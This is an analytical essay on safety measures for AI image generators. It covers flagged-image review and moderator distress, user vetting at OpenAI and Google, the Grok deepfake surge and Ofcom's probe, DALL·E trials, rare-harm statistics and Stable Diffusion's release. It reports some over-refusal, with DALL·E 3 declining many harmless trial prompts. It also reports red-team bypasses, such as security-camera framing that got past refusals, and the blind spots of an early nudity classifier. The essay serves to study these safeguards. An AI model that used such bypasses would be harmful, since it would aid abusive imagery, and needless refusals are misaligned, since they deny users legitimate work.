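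Lewitzka and colleagues found a similar split when they asked ordinary people whether disturbing images broke a set of rules modelled on Facebook's. More than 93% said yes for 14 of the images, but the share ranged from 35% to 89% for ten others. People disagreed, for example, about images of a knife held to someone's neck with no visible wound, which some would call torture and others wouldn't.

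OpenAI's 30% is the share of flagged images that its own reviewers thought broke the rules, so stricter reviewers might have confirmed many more. OpenAI gave no figure in that post for how often its reviewers agreed. A developer can settle disagreements by majority vote. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) did this with three annotators per image to test its automatic safety labels, which matched the majority on 81% of the images. But having three people review each image would raise the number of reviewers needed from 420 to about 1,250, and voting doesn't help when none of the three can see the relevant facts.

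### What review costs users

Reviewers could judge intent better if they had more context, such as the prompt, the user's earlier prompts or the photograph that the user uploaded. The developer has all of this on its servers, but showing it to reviewers makes the system more intrusive.

OpenAI's May figures cover downloaded images as well as publicly shared ones. Someone who saves a picture to their own computer would probably think of it as private, but it could still be flagged and then seen by a reviewer. Some of the most defensible uses are also the most sensitive. OpenAI's Joanne Jang told NPR that surgeons had used the model to show patients how their bodies might look after an operation. A filter for nudity or injury could easily flag such a picture, and a stranger would then look at it.

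At 30% precision, seven in ten flagged images are innocent, so most of the people whose images are reviewed have done nothing wrong. In the preview, reviewers saw at most about 1,050 innocent images in six weeks. If OpenAI had people check 0.05% of its images at the November 2026 volume, with the same precision, they would see about 1.4 million innocent images every week. Reviewing everything would be far worse for privacy, since people would see every private picture that anyone made. Having software first select which images people review is therefore better for privacy as well as accuracy.

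Users also behave differently when they think they could lose their account over a mistake. AlexTully was too afraid of a ban to try other wordings and find out which word had caused the warning. Another user in the thread wanted to review their flagged prompts but found them missing from the account's history. This is bad for the developer too, at least in a preview, because the developer wants testers to explore the system's limits and report what they find.

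One suggestion in the thread was to flag prompts silently and have staff review an account only after several flags. Users would see fewer threats, but they wouldn't know that staff were reading their prompts. Telling users about each flag and letting them contest it seems fairer. OpenAI now includes an appeal link in its account warning emails. Appeals also take staff time, which none of the estimates in the table include.

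### What review does to the reviewers

A reviewer's job is to look at images that other people shouldn't have to see. There don't seem to be good studies of people who review AI-generated images, but there is a growing literature on content moderators, who do similar work for social media and games.

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. About a quarter (24%) had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores typical of clinical depression. Over a third had come across child sexual abuse material at work. An earlier survey had found moderate to severe distress in 35% of moderators, but it recruited anonymous volunteers online, and people harmed by the job may be more willing to respond. The newer survey is less prone to this bias because 80% of the company's moderators took part.

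How often moderators see distressing content seems to matter. Those who saw it every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as those who saw it less often. A one-off survey can't prove that the content caused the distress, and the job isn't bad for everyone. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

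If daily exposure does cause the harm, the obvious remedy is to rotate people so that nobody does this work every day. A company would then need more trained staff, with about 2,100 people each spending one day a week on flagged images to cover the work of 420 full-time reviewers.

Another remedy is to make the images less vivid. Facebook lets its moderators blur pictures or view them in grey, and Lewitzka and colleagues tested whether this helps. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 309 people to judge the same 32 images in normal, blurred or grey versions. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and unwanted memories came back about equally often. In the second experiment, 365 people chose which version to view. Most of those who chose blur or grey believed it softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety were no better, and they rated their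 unwanted memories as more distressing. People who choose a blurred version may be more sensitive to begin with.

These results are a reason to doubt claims that moderators or their employers make about such tools without measuring the effect. They don't show that blurring is useless, because few of the participants had worked as moderators, the sessions were short, and nobody could adjust the blur for each image. An earlier study had found that being able to adjust it improved people's mood.

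The study *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people from varied backgrounds to rate the safety of AI-generated images. It gave participants a content warning and built up to 30 minutes of break time into the task. Red teamers may need similar care. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that they have to think up the disturbing material themselves, get the model to produce it, and then write down how harmful it is.

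Better flagging makes this problem worse because each reviewer sees more violations. A reviewer who glances at every image sees mostly harmless ones, such as cats and landscapes. At the table's assumed rate of 960 flagged images a day, a reviewer would see about 290 real violations daily if 30% of flags were correct, and more if the flagging became more precise. By comparison, OpenAI's reviewers together confirmed at most about 450 violations in the whole DALL·E 2 preview up to mid-May 2022.

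## Who gets early access, and what does vetting show about them?

Reviewers would see fewer disturbing images if fewer users tried to make them, so a developer has another reason to choose its users carefully. Developers have picked people they know, asked for applications, run waitlists, charged money, checked identity documents and required separate approval for sensitive features. These checks can establish who a user is, what they want the model for, and whether somebody could find them after an abuse. None of them measures behaviour, so a user can pass every check and still make a forbidden image.

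| Way of choosing users | Identity | Purpose | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal networks | Yes | Only by guesswork | Yes |
| Application | As the applicant states it | As the applicant states it | If the details are true |
| Waitlist | An email address | No | Hardly |
| Payment | A payment method, perhaps in a false name | No | If the details are true |
| Identity check on a company | Yes, for whoever applies | As the applicant states it | Yes, but not for the company's own customers |
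| Approval for one feature | Usually, from the existing account | Staff can question it | Yes, with the same gap |

### Acquaintances, applicants and waitlists

A company that first gives access to people it knows, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, can identify its users and trace what they do without any paperwork. Staff and their friends could also lose a job or a friendship, as well as an account, if they misuse the model. But the company has only a rough idea of what they want from the model, and it soon runs out of people it knows.

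Developers can use applications to consider customers they don't already know. In late 2024, companies could request access to Google's image model Imagen through a form called *Imagen on Vertex AI Access Request*. They gave their name, industry, the email addresses of everyone who needed access and the number of the cloud project that would use the model. One version of the form offered Imagen 2 through an allowlist, a list of customers approved according to their use case. Applicants for the newer Imagen 3 joined a waitlist and needed further approval.

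An applicant who plans to make fake nudes can write "fashion retail" on the form, but the answer may still be useful later. If a customer who applied as a furniture shop starts generating pictures of politicians, the developer has a specific reason to look at the account and can cite the broken promise when closing it. This only works if somebody compares what customers do with what they said they would do.

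Reading applications also takes staff time. In a Google forum thread, *How to enable Person and face generation via vertexai api*, one applicant reported hearing nothing for a month or two after sending in project details.

Joining a waitlist shows that someone gave an email address and was willing to wait. Developers use waitlists to control how fast they add users. A developer that admits people from the list at random also gets a more representative sample of the public than if it chose whom to invite, although people who sign up early are probably keener on the technology than most.

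### What OpenAI asks of companies

OpenAI has a stricter check for companies that use its models through the API, where one customer can automate thousands of requests. OpenAI's guide *Image generation* says developers "may need" to verify their organization before using the GPT Image models.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and OpenAI can require either or both:

- **Business verification** covers the company. It supplies its legal name, address, official documents and accurate information about its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these with business-registration or tax records and screen the company for risk.
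- **Identity verification** covers a person, who photographs an original government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. OpenAI rejects expired documents, photocopies, screenshots and digital ID cards.

Each person can verify only one account or organization, and trying to verify more may lead OpenAI to block access. The rule was looser at first. Singh reported in Business Standard in 2025 that an ID could verify one organization every 90 days, which would have allowed about four a year. The tighter rule helps enforcement because, if OpenAI closes an abusive account, the owner needs another person's documents to get a new verified one. If signing up took only an email address, the owner could be back in minutes.

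Heavy use doesn't exempt a customer from verification. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer on Tier 5, a level for heavy users, reported being refused the image model GPT Image 1 because they weren't verified. Spending does affect how much a customer can use a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2*, customers on the free tier can't use that model, and OpenAI automatically raises a customer's usage limits as they send more requests and spend more. A patient abuser with money could presumably get both access and higher limits.

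The process also turns away people who have done nothing wrong. In another thread, *Problem with verification on platform*, a user failed the check for GPT Image 2 despite following the instructions, suspected that the photo was poor and found no button to try again. OpenAI warns on its help page that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't explain a decision further, though it allows retries or appeals in some cases. This is hard on legitimate users, but if staff could override the check, an impostor could persuade them to do so.

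A bigger weakness is that OpenAI verifies the company that holds the account, not the customers who write the prompts. An app with a million users may have one verified person behind it. OpenAI lets the company attach an identifier for each end user to help detect abuse, but doesn't require it. Some companies also resell access. Magnific's *OpenAI GPT Image 2* offers the model through Magnific's own API, so another company can build on that API, and OpenAI is then a step further from the end user. OpenAI can still cut off the reseller, which gives the reseller a reason to do some vetting, but the reseller decides how much.

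### Google's approval for pictures of people

Google has required approval for one feature rather than for the whole model. In *Imagen 3*, a thread on a Google forum, a user called Rival117 quoted an error message in which Google described images containing people as "currently an allowlist-only feature" and told customers to contact their Google representative. Rival117 asked how to reach one.

The reasoning behind such a rule is sensible. The worst abuses of image models nearly all involve depictions of people, which a customer such as a furniture shop doesn't need. By reviewing only the customers who want to depict people, a developer can focus its limited staff time on the riskiest uses and let everyone else start at once.

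Google later relaxed the rule a great deal. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a setting that lets customers allow people of all ages, adults only, or no people or faces. Imagen 4 defaults to all ages, so its customers could generate images of children without changing a setting, whereas Imagen 3 customers might have waited months for permission to generate images of adults. Google's content filters still applied, so not every picture of a child was allowed. Some approvals also remained, since Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a filter that blocks children where the customer's settings or "allowlisting" don't permit them.

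The same guidelines are unclear about who may loosen the filters. They tell customers to ask their account team for the ability to modify a safety threshold, but also describe a parameter that lets customers adjust how aggressively Google filters sensitive content.

Google has since moved its customers off Imagen. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date and named the Gemini image models as the replacement. It is less clear what approval customers need to use those models. In *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, Davi Pereira asked Google for permission to depict minors with one of them. Pereira's company, Wishtoria, makes personalized picture books in Brazil, each based on one photograph a parent supplies. Pereira offered documents on the legal basis and data deletion, and asked whether there was a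 form to fill in. The reply suggested contacting a sales representative "if you have one", or trying another forum. It didn't say whether Google required approval or who could give it.

Sending these requests through sales has two drawbacks. Small companies often have no representative, and a representative's job of winning customers conflicts with having to turn some of them away.

Pereira's request also shows the limits of vetting by application. The company has an innocent use for a system that turns a photograph of a real child into new pictures of that child, but the gravest misuse needs the same capability. A reviewer can check that the company exists, ask how it obtains parents' consent and read its deletion policy, but the parents upload the photographs, and the reviewer has no way of knowing who they are. Google can learn what the company intends from its application, but can learn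 what the company's customers are doing only by checking the images themselves.

### Why a quiet preview says little about the public

The people a developer vets most carefully are also the least useful for predicting what the public will do. Part of the problem is the small size of the group. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would use an image model to harm somebody. Among the 1.5 million people using DALL·E 2 in September 2022, that would be 1,500 people. If a developer picks *n* people at random for its preview, the chance that the preview contains none of them is:

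(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A group of 400 people, the size of OpenAI's first preview, has a 67% chance of containing no such person, even if it is perfectly representative. With 10,000 people, the chance falls to about one in 22,000.

Developers don't choose preview users at random, which makes the inference from a preview to the public even weaker. If only one in 10,000 of a company's acquaintances would abuse the model, a preview with 400 of them would have a 96% chance of including no abusers. That chance would be the same even if one in 100 members of the public would abuse it, because the acquaintances' behavior doesn't depend on how strangers behave. Inviting more acquaintances would only give the developer a more precise estimate of the abuse rate among acquaintances.

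People may also behave better in a preview than they would after public release. In the spring of 2022, access to DALL·E 2 was scarce and carried some prestige, and anyone OpenAI banned could not easily open another account. An employee who tested the limits would have had to explain it to colleagues. The same person might be less careful when using a public service with an anonymous email address.

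This weakens one of the reasons OpenAI gave for its first expansion, the low rate of flagged images in May 2022, because that rate came from users it had admitted before turning to the waitlist. OpenAI could have run a better test by drawing the first thousand people from the waitlist at random, waiting a few weeks, and comparing their rate with the original group's. If the two were close, it would have had some evidence that the original users were typical. If not, it would have found out after admitting only a thousand more people.

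In OpenAI's preview, reviewers confirmed violations in less than 0.015% of the images that people downloaded or shared, according to the company's May figures. The most comparable figure for a public tool comes from Fontana and colleagues, who found abuse in about 3% of Grok's image conversations, a rate at least 200 times as high. Much of this difference probably comes from how the products worked and how violations were measured. Grok's users could alter a stranger's photograph in a public thread, and OpenAI's figure leaves out every violation that nobody flagged. But some of the difference very likely comes from who the users were.

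### Grok and the paywall

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not begin with a small group. Grok's image tool was widely available on X around the start of January 2026, when users began producing sexualized images of real women and children in large numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, describes users altering photographs to remove women's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in explicit scenes. Many victims said that X had not answered their reports and that the images stayed up.

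Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analysed the images that the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, 85% of everything the account generated. Five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour in the same period.

Oh's number isn't a count of illegal images, since "sexually suggestive" is a broad category and some users may have been editing pictures of themselves. It also covers one day at the height of a craze. On the other hand, it leaves out everything people made with Grok outside X.

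Oh's figures imply that the account posted about 190,000 images that day. A staff of about 46 could have looked at each one for five seconds. xAI could have afforded that many reviewers, so the volume doesn't explain why the images kept appearing.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing by Grok on X to paying subscribers, but left the separate Grok app open. The argument for the change was that X has subscribers' card details and can more easily identify those who misuse the tool. Musk had already said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

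The British government called the change "insulting" to victims. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said it simply turned a feature for creating unlawful images "into a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, told Fortune that users had made explicit images from photographs on her profile, including some that she said showed her as a minor. She considered the restriction "not effective at all" because many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. She also objected that it left victims to report the culprits and left the police to track them down.

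Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, doubted that X could identify the culprits, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He added that tracing somebody happens after the image exists, and that the change did not meaningfully limit the model.

The critics have the stronger argument. Traceability deters offenders only if the victim discovers and reports the image, the police take up the case, X hands over its records, and the records are genuine. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the police would identify one offender in 16. X could act faster by closing the account itself. But St. Clair's subscription cost $8 a month, and at that price an offender with another card can return the same day. OpenAI's rule of one organization per person makes returning much harder.

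The paywall's one advantage was that it shut out most of X's users, which probably prevented many images that people would have made on a whim. Removing most users at random would have done the same, so this is an argument for having fewer users rather than for letting in those who pay. The open app also weakened the effect, because people who wouldn't pay could use it instead.

### From limiting users to limiting images

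The paywall was xAI's main response for only five days. *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026, Reuters) reports that the company announced restrictions on image editing for all Grok users late on 14 January. X told the British regulator Ofcom that it had taken steps to prevent people from using the Grok account to create intimate images of others. These measures restricted what anyone could make, whether or not they paid, which Ajder had found the paywall failed to do.

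Abuse seems to have fallen a long way afterwards. Fontana and colleagues collected their conversations after both changes and found a rate of about 3%, far below Oh's 85%. Oh counted all sexualized images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which Grok had sexualized a real person without consent. Even if every conversation whose images they couldn't retrieve had been abusive, the rate would have been under 6%. The different definitions could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

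These two studies cannot show how much of the fall was due to the paywall, because Oh's count ended before the first restriction and the later study began after the second. Separating the effect of charging users from the effect of restricting images would have required a count between 9 and 14 January, using the same method as Oh's.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still generated sexualized images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. This shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. It is still a bad failure, because a filter usually can't detect whether the subject consented, but in these cases users had told Grok that the subject had not.

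In June, International Business Times UK reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, but it matters just as much to the women in them. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The case will test whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

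### What Ofcom has done so far

Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). The paywall began on the day of that deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and kept it open after the measures of 14 January, which it called "a welcome development".

The investigation is about whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act, a British law on what platforms must do about illegal and harmful content. These include taking steps to stop people from seeing intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, and removing such material quickly. X also had to update its risk assessment before significantly changing its service. This comes close to legally requiring platforms to consider the risks before releasing an image tool to everyone, although they don't have to preview the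 tool with a small group first. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

The law fits a social network better than an image model. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI, which built the model and offered it in a separate app, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Ofcom could examine how images spread on X. Figueiredo (2026) reported for MLex that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, opened its own investigation the same day, covering both X and xAI.

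Later that month, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it managed. This is a good way to check access restrictions because researchers can see what a given kind of account can do without relying on the company's description.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one gap in X's age checks. Under specific conditions, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could still open pornography that the checks were meant to restrict. The gap had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it. A platform can verify ages correctly and still fail in this way if some route to the content doesn't use the result.

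On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It dropped the children's duties for the time being and made no findings on them. Nine months after opening the case, it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision against X. It aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

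## What do developers learn from a small group of early users?

xAI learned what people would do with Grok's image tool from victims and regulators. OpenAI tried to find out such things earlier with DALL·E 3, the successor to DALL·E 2, by letting a small group use an unfinished version in 2023. The trial gave OpenAI a good measure of the faults that occurred often, along with realistic images for testing its filters. It was too small to reveal most rare harms.

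### The DALL·E 3 trial

OpenAI gave the early version to a small number of "alpha" users (first outside testers) in ChatGPT and some trusted users on the chat service Discord. It then analysed more than 100,000 requests from the trial.

About 3,500 images contained public figures, which OpenAI gives as "less than 2.6%" of the total. That puts the total at roughly 135,000 images or more, so either users made at least that many requests or some requests returned more than one image.

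Some prompts produced images of public figures without naming them. A prompt for "a famous pop-star", for example, could produce a real one. A list of banned names can't stop this, because the prompt doesn't contain a name. In response, OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse some of these requests, expanded the list of blocked names, and added a classifier that checked finished images for public figures. Only the classifier checks the image, so it is probably the main defence against public figures the prompt didn't name.

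OpenAI then tested the changes on two sets of 500 prompts. A language model wrote the first set, which asked for public figures outright, such as Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach. With the early version, 2.5% of the resulting images contained public figures, and with the launch version none did. The second set consisted of prompts from the trial that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures. At launch, about 0.7% of these still produced them. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system blocked another 29.0%, and the rest produced images without public figures.

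The trial prompts were the harder test, since real users don't always say whom they want to see. If OpenAI had used only the artificial prompts, it could have concluded that the problem was solved. The trial prompts also give some idea of the system's main drawback, which is that it can refuse harmless requests. It turned down more than three-fifths of the trial prompts, and some of those users may not have wanted a famous face.

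The second finding was that the people in the trial's images were mostly white, young and female. ChatGPT already rewrote users' requests into more detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, so OpenAI instructed it to describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified any. This sometimes went wrong in early versions. A request about tiny potato kings, for example, came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potatoes.

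OpenAI also tried to fix the problem the trial had identified by having a second language model revise the prompts. On its internal test of how well the rewriting worked, the original instructions scored 60.8, the new ones 64.0, and the new ones with a second model up to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, citing speed, performance and user experience. This gave about a fifth of the largest improvement it had measured.

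OpenAI gives less detail about the third finding, which was that the early version sometimes produced images that broke the content policy in unusual cases, such as nudity in a medical setting. OpenAI used these examples to improve the system.

### Testing the filter on real users' images

The trial was probably most useful for testing the classifier that checks finished images for nudity and sexual content. OpenAI measured the classifier by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sexual image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and a perfect classifier would reach 100%.

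The next table shows how successive versions did on images from the trial and on a set OpenAI labelled "redteam2", which presumably came from red teaming.

| Version of the classifier | AUC, red-team images | AUC, trial images | Sexual trial images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 98.4 | 63.7 | 73.5% |
| Better training settings | 99.3 | 73.9 | 83.0% |
| Corrected labels | 99.1 | 81.1 | 89.8% |
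| More corrected data | 98.8 | 82.6 | 92.5% |
| Artificial images with small sexual areas | 98.8 | 85.1 | 92.5% |
| Checking three parts of each image | Not given | Not given | 93.9% |

The first version of the classifier was nearly perfect on red-team images but not much better than guessing on images made by ordinary testers. OpenAI would have known from scores of 88.9 and 84.1 on two other test sets that the classifier needed some work, but neither score suggested a problem this large. This is the best evidence in the system card that developers can learn something from early users that they don't learn from red teamers.

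OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. One possibility is that red teamers were trying to get sexual images and produced blatant ones, while the trial had more borderline cases.

Part of the problem was how OpenAI had labelled the training images. At first, it gave each image the label that a text filter had given its prompt, so a harmless picture counted as sexual if the filter flagged the prompt. To correct this, OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores how sexual a picture looks, and had people check 1,024 images to decide which score should count as a violation.

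The classifier also missed images where only a small area was sexual. To correct this, OpenAI made training examples by pasting a sexual picture over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pictures into other images, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to recognize the pasting. The last change was for images that weren't square, because the classifier had been processing only the middle of them. On a difficult set of 64 images, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50.

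These changes reduced the share of sexual trial images that the classifier missed from 26.5% to 6.1%. On a separate test set, wrongly flagged images also fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, so the improvement didn't come just from making the filter stricter. The final figures may still make the classifier look slightly better than it is, because OpenAI compared several versions on the same trial images, which tends to favour whichever version happens to suit those images. OpenAI would need new images from new users to check this.

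### The July 2022 change to images of people

During the DALL·E 2 preview, early users reported biased images, and OpenAI used their reports to inform a fix. The fix, introduced on 18 July 2022, applied to prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter".

OpenAI didn't say how the technique worked, but users soon figured it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes an experiment by Andy Baio, who gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". It returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words to the end of some prompts, which the model rendered on the signs. A spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022) that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, weighted by the world's population.

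OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The figure comes from an internal evaluation and measures people's impressions of diversity. OpenAI didn't publish the share of users who saw diversity before or after the change. If that share rose twelvefold, it started at no more than about 8.3%, but it could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

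The ratio also doesn't measure stereotypes. Pictures of nurses from a dozen countries would look diverse even if every nurse were a woman. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) used a stricter measure, comparing DALL·E 2's images of 43 occupations with American labour statistics. The share of women was within about five percentage points of the real figure for only eight occupations. Almost none of the chief executives or programmers in the images were women. The study doesn't test the July change, which may not have applied to its images, but it shows how much a measure of bias can differ from a user's impression of diversity.

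Naik and Nushi also added words to prompts themselves. This generally made the images more varied, but it didn't always work. When they specified a worker's gender, 5% of DALL·E 2's images showed the other gender. Prompts for a "black mail carrier" produced images of white people.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed the user's prompt but not the model. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford made a similar point to New Scientist, calling the change a "sticking plaster". They're right that the model was no less biased, but to someone who asks for a firefighter, the picture matters more than how OpenAI produced it. The stronger complaint is that users couldn't tell that the system was changing their prompts, or judge how well it did so.

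### What red teamers already knew

Early users of DALL·E 2 supplied examples, from ordinary use, of biases that were already known. *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don't See*, a Wired article excerpted in Machine Learning Times, reports that red teamers and OpenAI had found that the model drew white men by default, sexualized women and reinforced racial stereotypes.

The same is true of some of the DALL·E 3 findings.

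| Finding in the DALL·E 3 trial | What OpenAI already knew | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures in about 3,500 images | Red teamers had found that they could appear without a name in the prompt | Refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier for finished images |
| People mostly white, young and female | DALL·E 2 also favoured white people, but more often men | ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts |
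| Nudity in medical settings | No earlier finding given | Improvements based on the examples |
| Weak detection of sexual trial images | The classifier did very well on red-team images | Better labels, training data and image checks |

Red teamers' results show that a failure is possible, but they don't show much about how often ordinary users will run into it. The trial provided a frequency for public figures, who appeared in roughly one image in 40. A developer with limited time would treat a failure at that rate differently from one that only an expert could produce.

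The finding about gender shows why the developer has to repeat these tests for each model. Naik and Nushi found that when asked just for a person, DALL·E 2 drew a man 70% of the time, whereas DALL·E 3 leaned towards women. OpenAI says DALL·E 3's biases resemble those of DALL·E 2, which is true of race and age but apparently not of gender. OpenAI had loosened the training-data filters that removed too many pictures of women, and this may have contributed to the reversal. A fix that only added more women would have made DALL·E 3's images less balanced.

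Developers can't count on newer models being fairer, either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, showing people in 20 occupations, and 76.4% showed men. SDXL, one of the later versions, was more skewed than the much older SD 1.5. A preliminary comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations.

Red teamers test things that few early users would try. For DALL·E 3, they asked for chemical weapon diagrams, which came out inaccurate, and fake official documents, which weren't very convincing. They also found that asking for grainy security-camera footage could bypass refusals and make invented events more believable.

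The contributions of early users and red teamers can't always be separated. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* credits both groups together with exposing gaps in the company's handling of sexual imagery. OpenAI can also reuse what either group finds. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes turning red teamers' results into automated tests for later models, but warns that the findings can go out of date as models change.

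### Harms too rare for a trial to find

A trial of 100,000 requests is more than large enough to find common problems. A harm that occurs once in 100 requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 requests, but rare harms are much harder to find.

Suppose that each request has a probability *p* of producing a particular harm. As with the chance that a preview contains no abusers, the chance that none of *n* independent requests produces the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

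1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table compares a trial of 100,000 requests, counting one image per request, with the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November 2026.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance that the trial includes it | Average number a week at 4 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 400,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 40,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 400 |

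A developer could therefore run a trial as large as DALL·E 3's, see no sign of a one-in-a-million harm, and then have it happen about 4,000 times a week. If the filters caught these images at the same rate as sexual images in the trial, 93.9%, about 240 a week would still reach users. The true number would probably be higher, because OpenAI used known examples to improve that classifier, and a developer would have no examples of a harm it hadn't seen.

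The average number of harms is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing at least one. A one-in-100,000 harm occurs once on average in 100,000 requests, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur at all. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives the chance of a harmful output as approximately 1 for a million daily queries with a one-in-a-million risk. That is the average number of harmful outputs, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

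A trial needs about 3 million requests to have a 95% chance of including a harm that occurs once in a million requests. The DALL·E 2 preview produced that many images in its first six weeks, so a preview with a few hundred users can, in theory, be large enough. But the developer also has to notice the harmful image. If its software and reviewers would recognize only one in ten such images, the chance of finding one among 3 million falls from 95% to 26%.

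The formula is also too optimistic about small groups because it treats requests as independent. A user who discovers a trick may repeat it 50 times while no one else thinks of it. Discovering such tricks then depends on how many different people take part and whether they resemble the public, which hand-picked users usually don't.

### Estimating what the trial missed

Developers could also estimate rare failures without a larger trial, using methods that researchers have developed for language models. These methods rely on the fact that the same prompt can produce different results each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Image models also vary from one attempt to the next,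 so a prompt that gave an early user an acceptable picture could give a later user a forbidden one.

A developer can get more information from each test prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a particular harm, even if that probability is very small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then look at the riskiest prompts. A larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one, and they found that the risk from the worst prompt grows predictably with the size of the set.

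To make a forecast, the researchers convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

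Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a developer would learn more from such a forecast than from a trial in which nothing happened. For an image model, the developer could generate thousands of pictures from each of the trial's most worrying prompts and have a classifier check them. Nobody in the trial would have to encounter the harm first. The method would need testing on image models, though, and the forecast would miss any harm that the classifier can't recognize.

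Jones and colleagues also assume that people will keep asking for the same kinds of things, in the same proportions, as in the test prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore forecast what would happen if millions of people used the model as its early users had, but not if new users asked for something else.

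## Does restricting one model help once a similar model can be downloaded?

A developer's forecasts cover only its own model, but people can also use others. From 22 August 2022, anyone with a good graphics card could download Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL·E 2 from the London start-up Stability AI, and run it without limits. OpenAI's controls could do little about people willing to install it, but they probably still prevented some abuse by people who use whatever is easiest.

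### Stable Diffusion's two weeks of staging

Stability AI also released its model in stages, but got through them in roughly two weeks:

1. More than 10,000 testers used a hosted version through Discord. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, they made 1.7 million images a day, not far short of what DALL·E 2's 1.5 million users made in September.
2. On 10 August, the company announced that about 1,000 researchers would get the weights, ActuIA reports. Hugging Face hosted the file for approved applicants.
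3. Around the middle of the month, Stability AI opened DreamStudio, a website where anyone could type in prompts.
4. The weights leaked. Solaiman puts this 12 days after the first hosted release. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers who criticized both companies in a 2022 essay, put it a few days before 22 August.
5. On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights.

A leak was likely. If each of 1,000 recipients had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing on the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Keeping that figure below 5% would require each recipient's chance to be under about one in 19,000. Solaiman calls restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share things within the same circles, and the developer can't see when someone sends the weights to a colleague.

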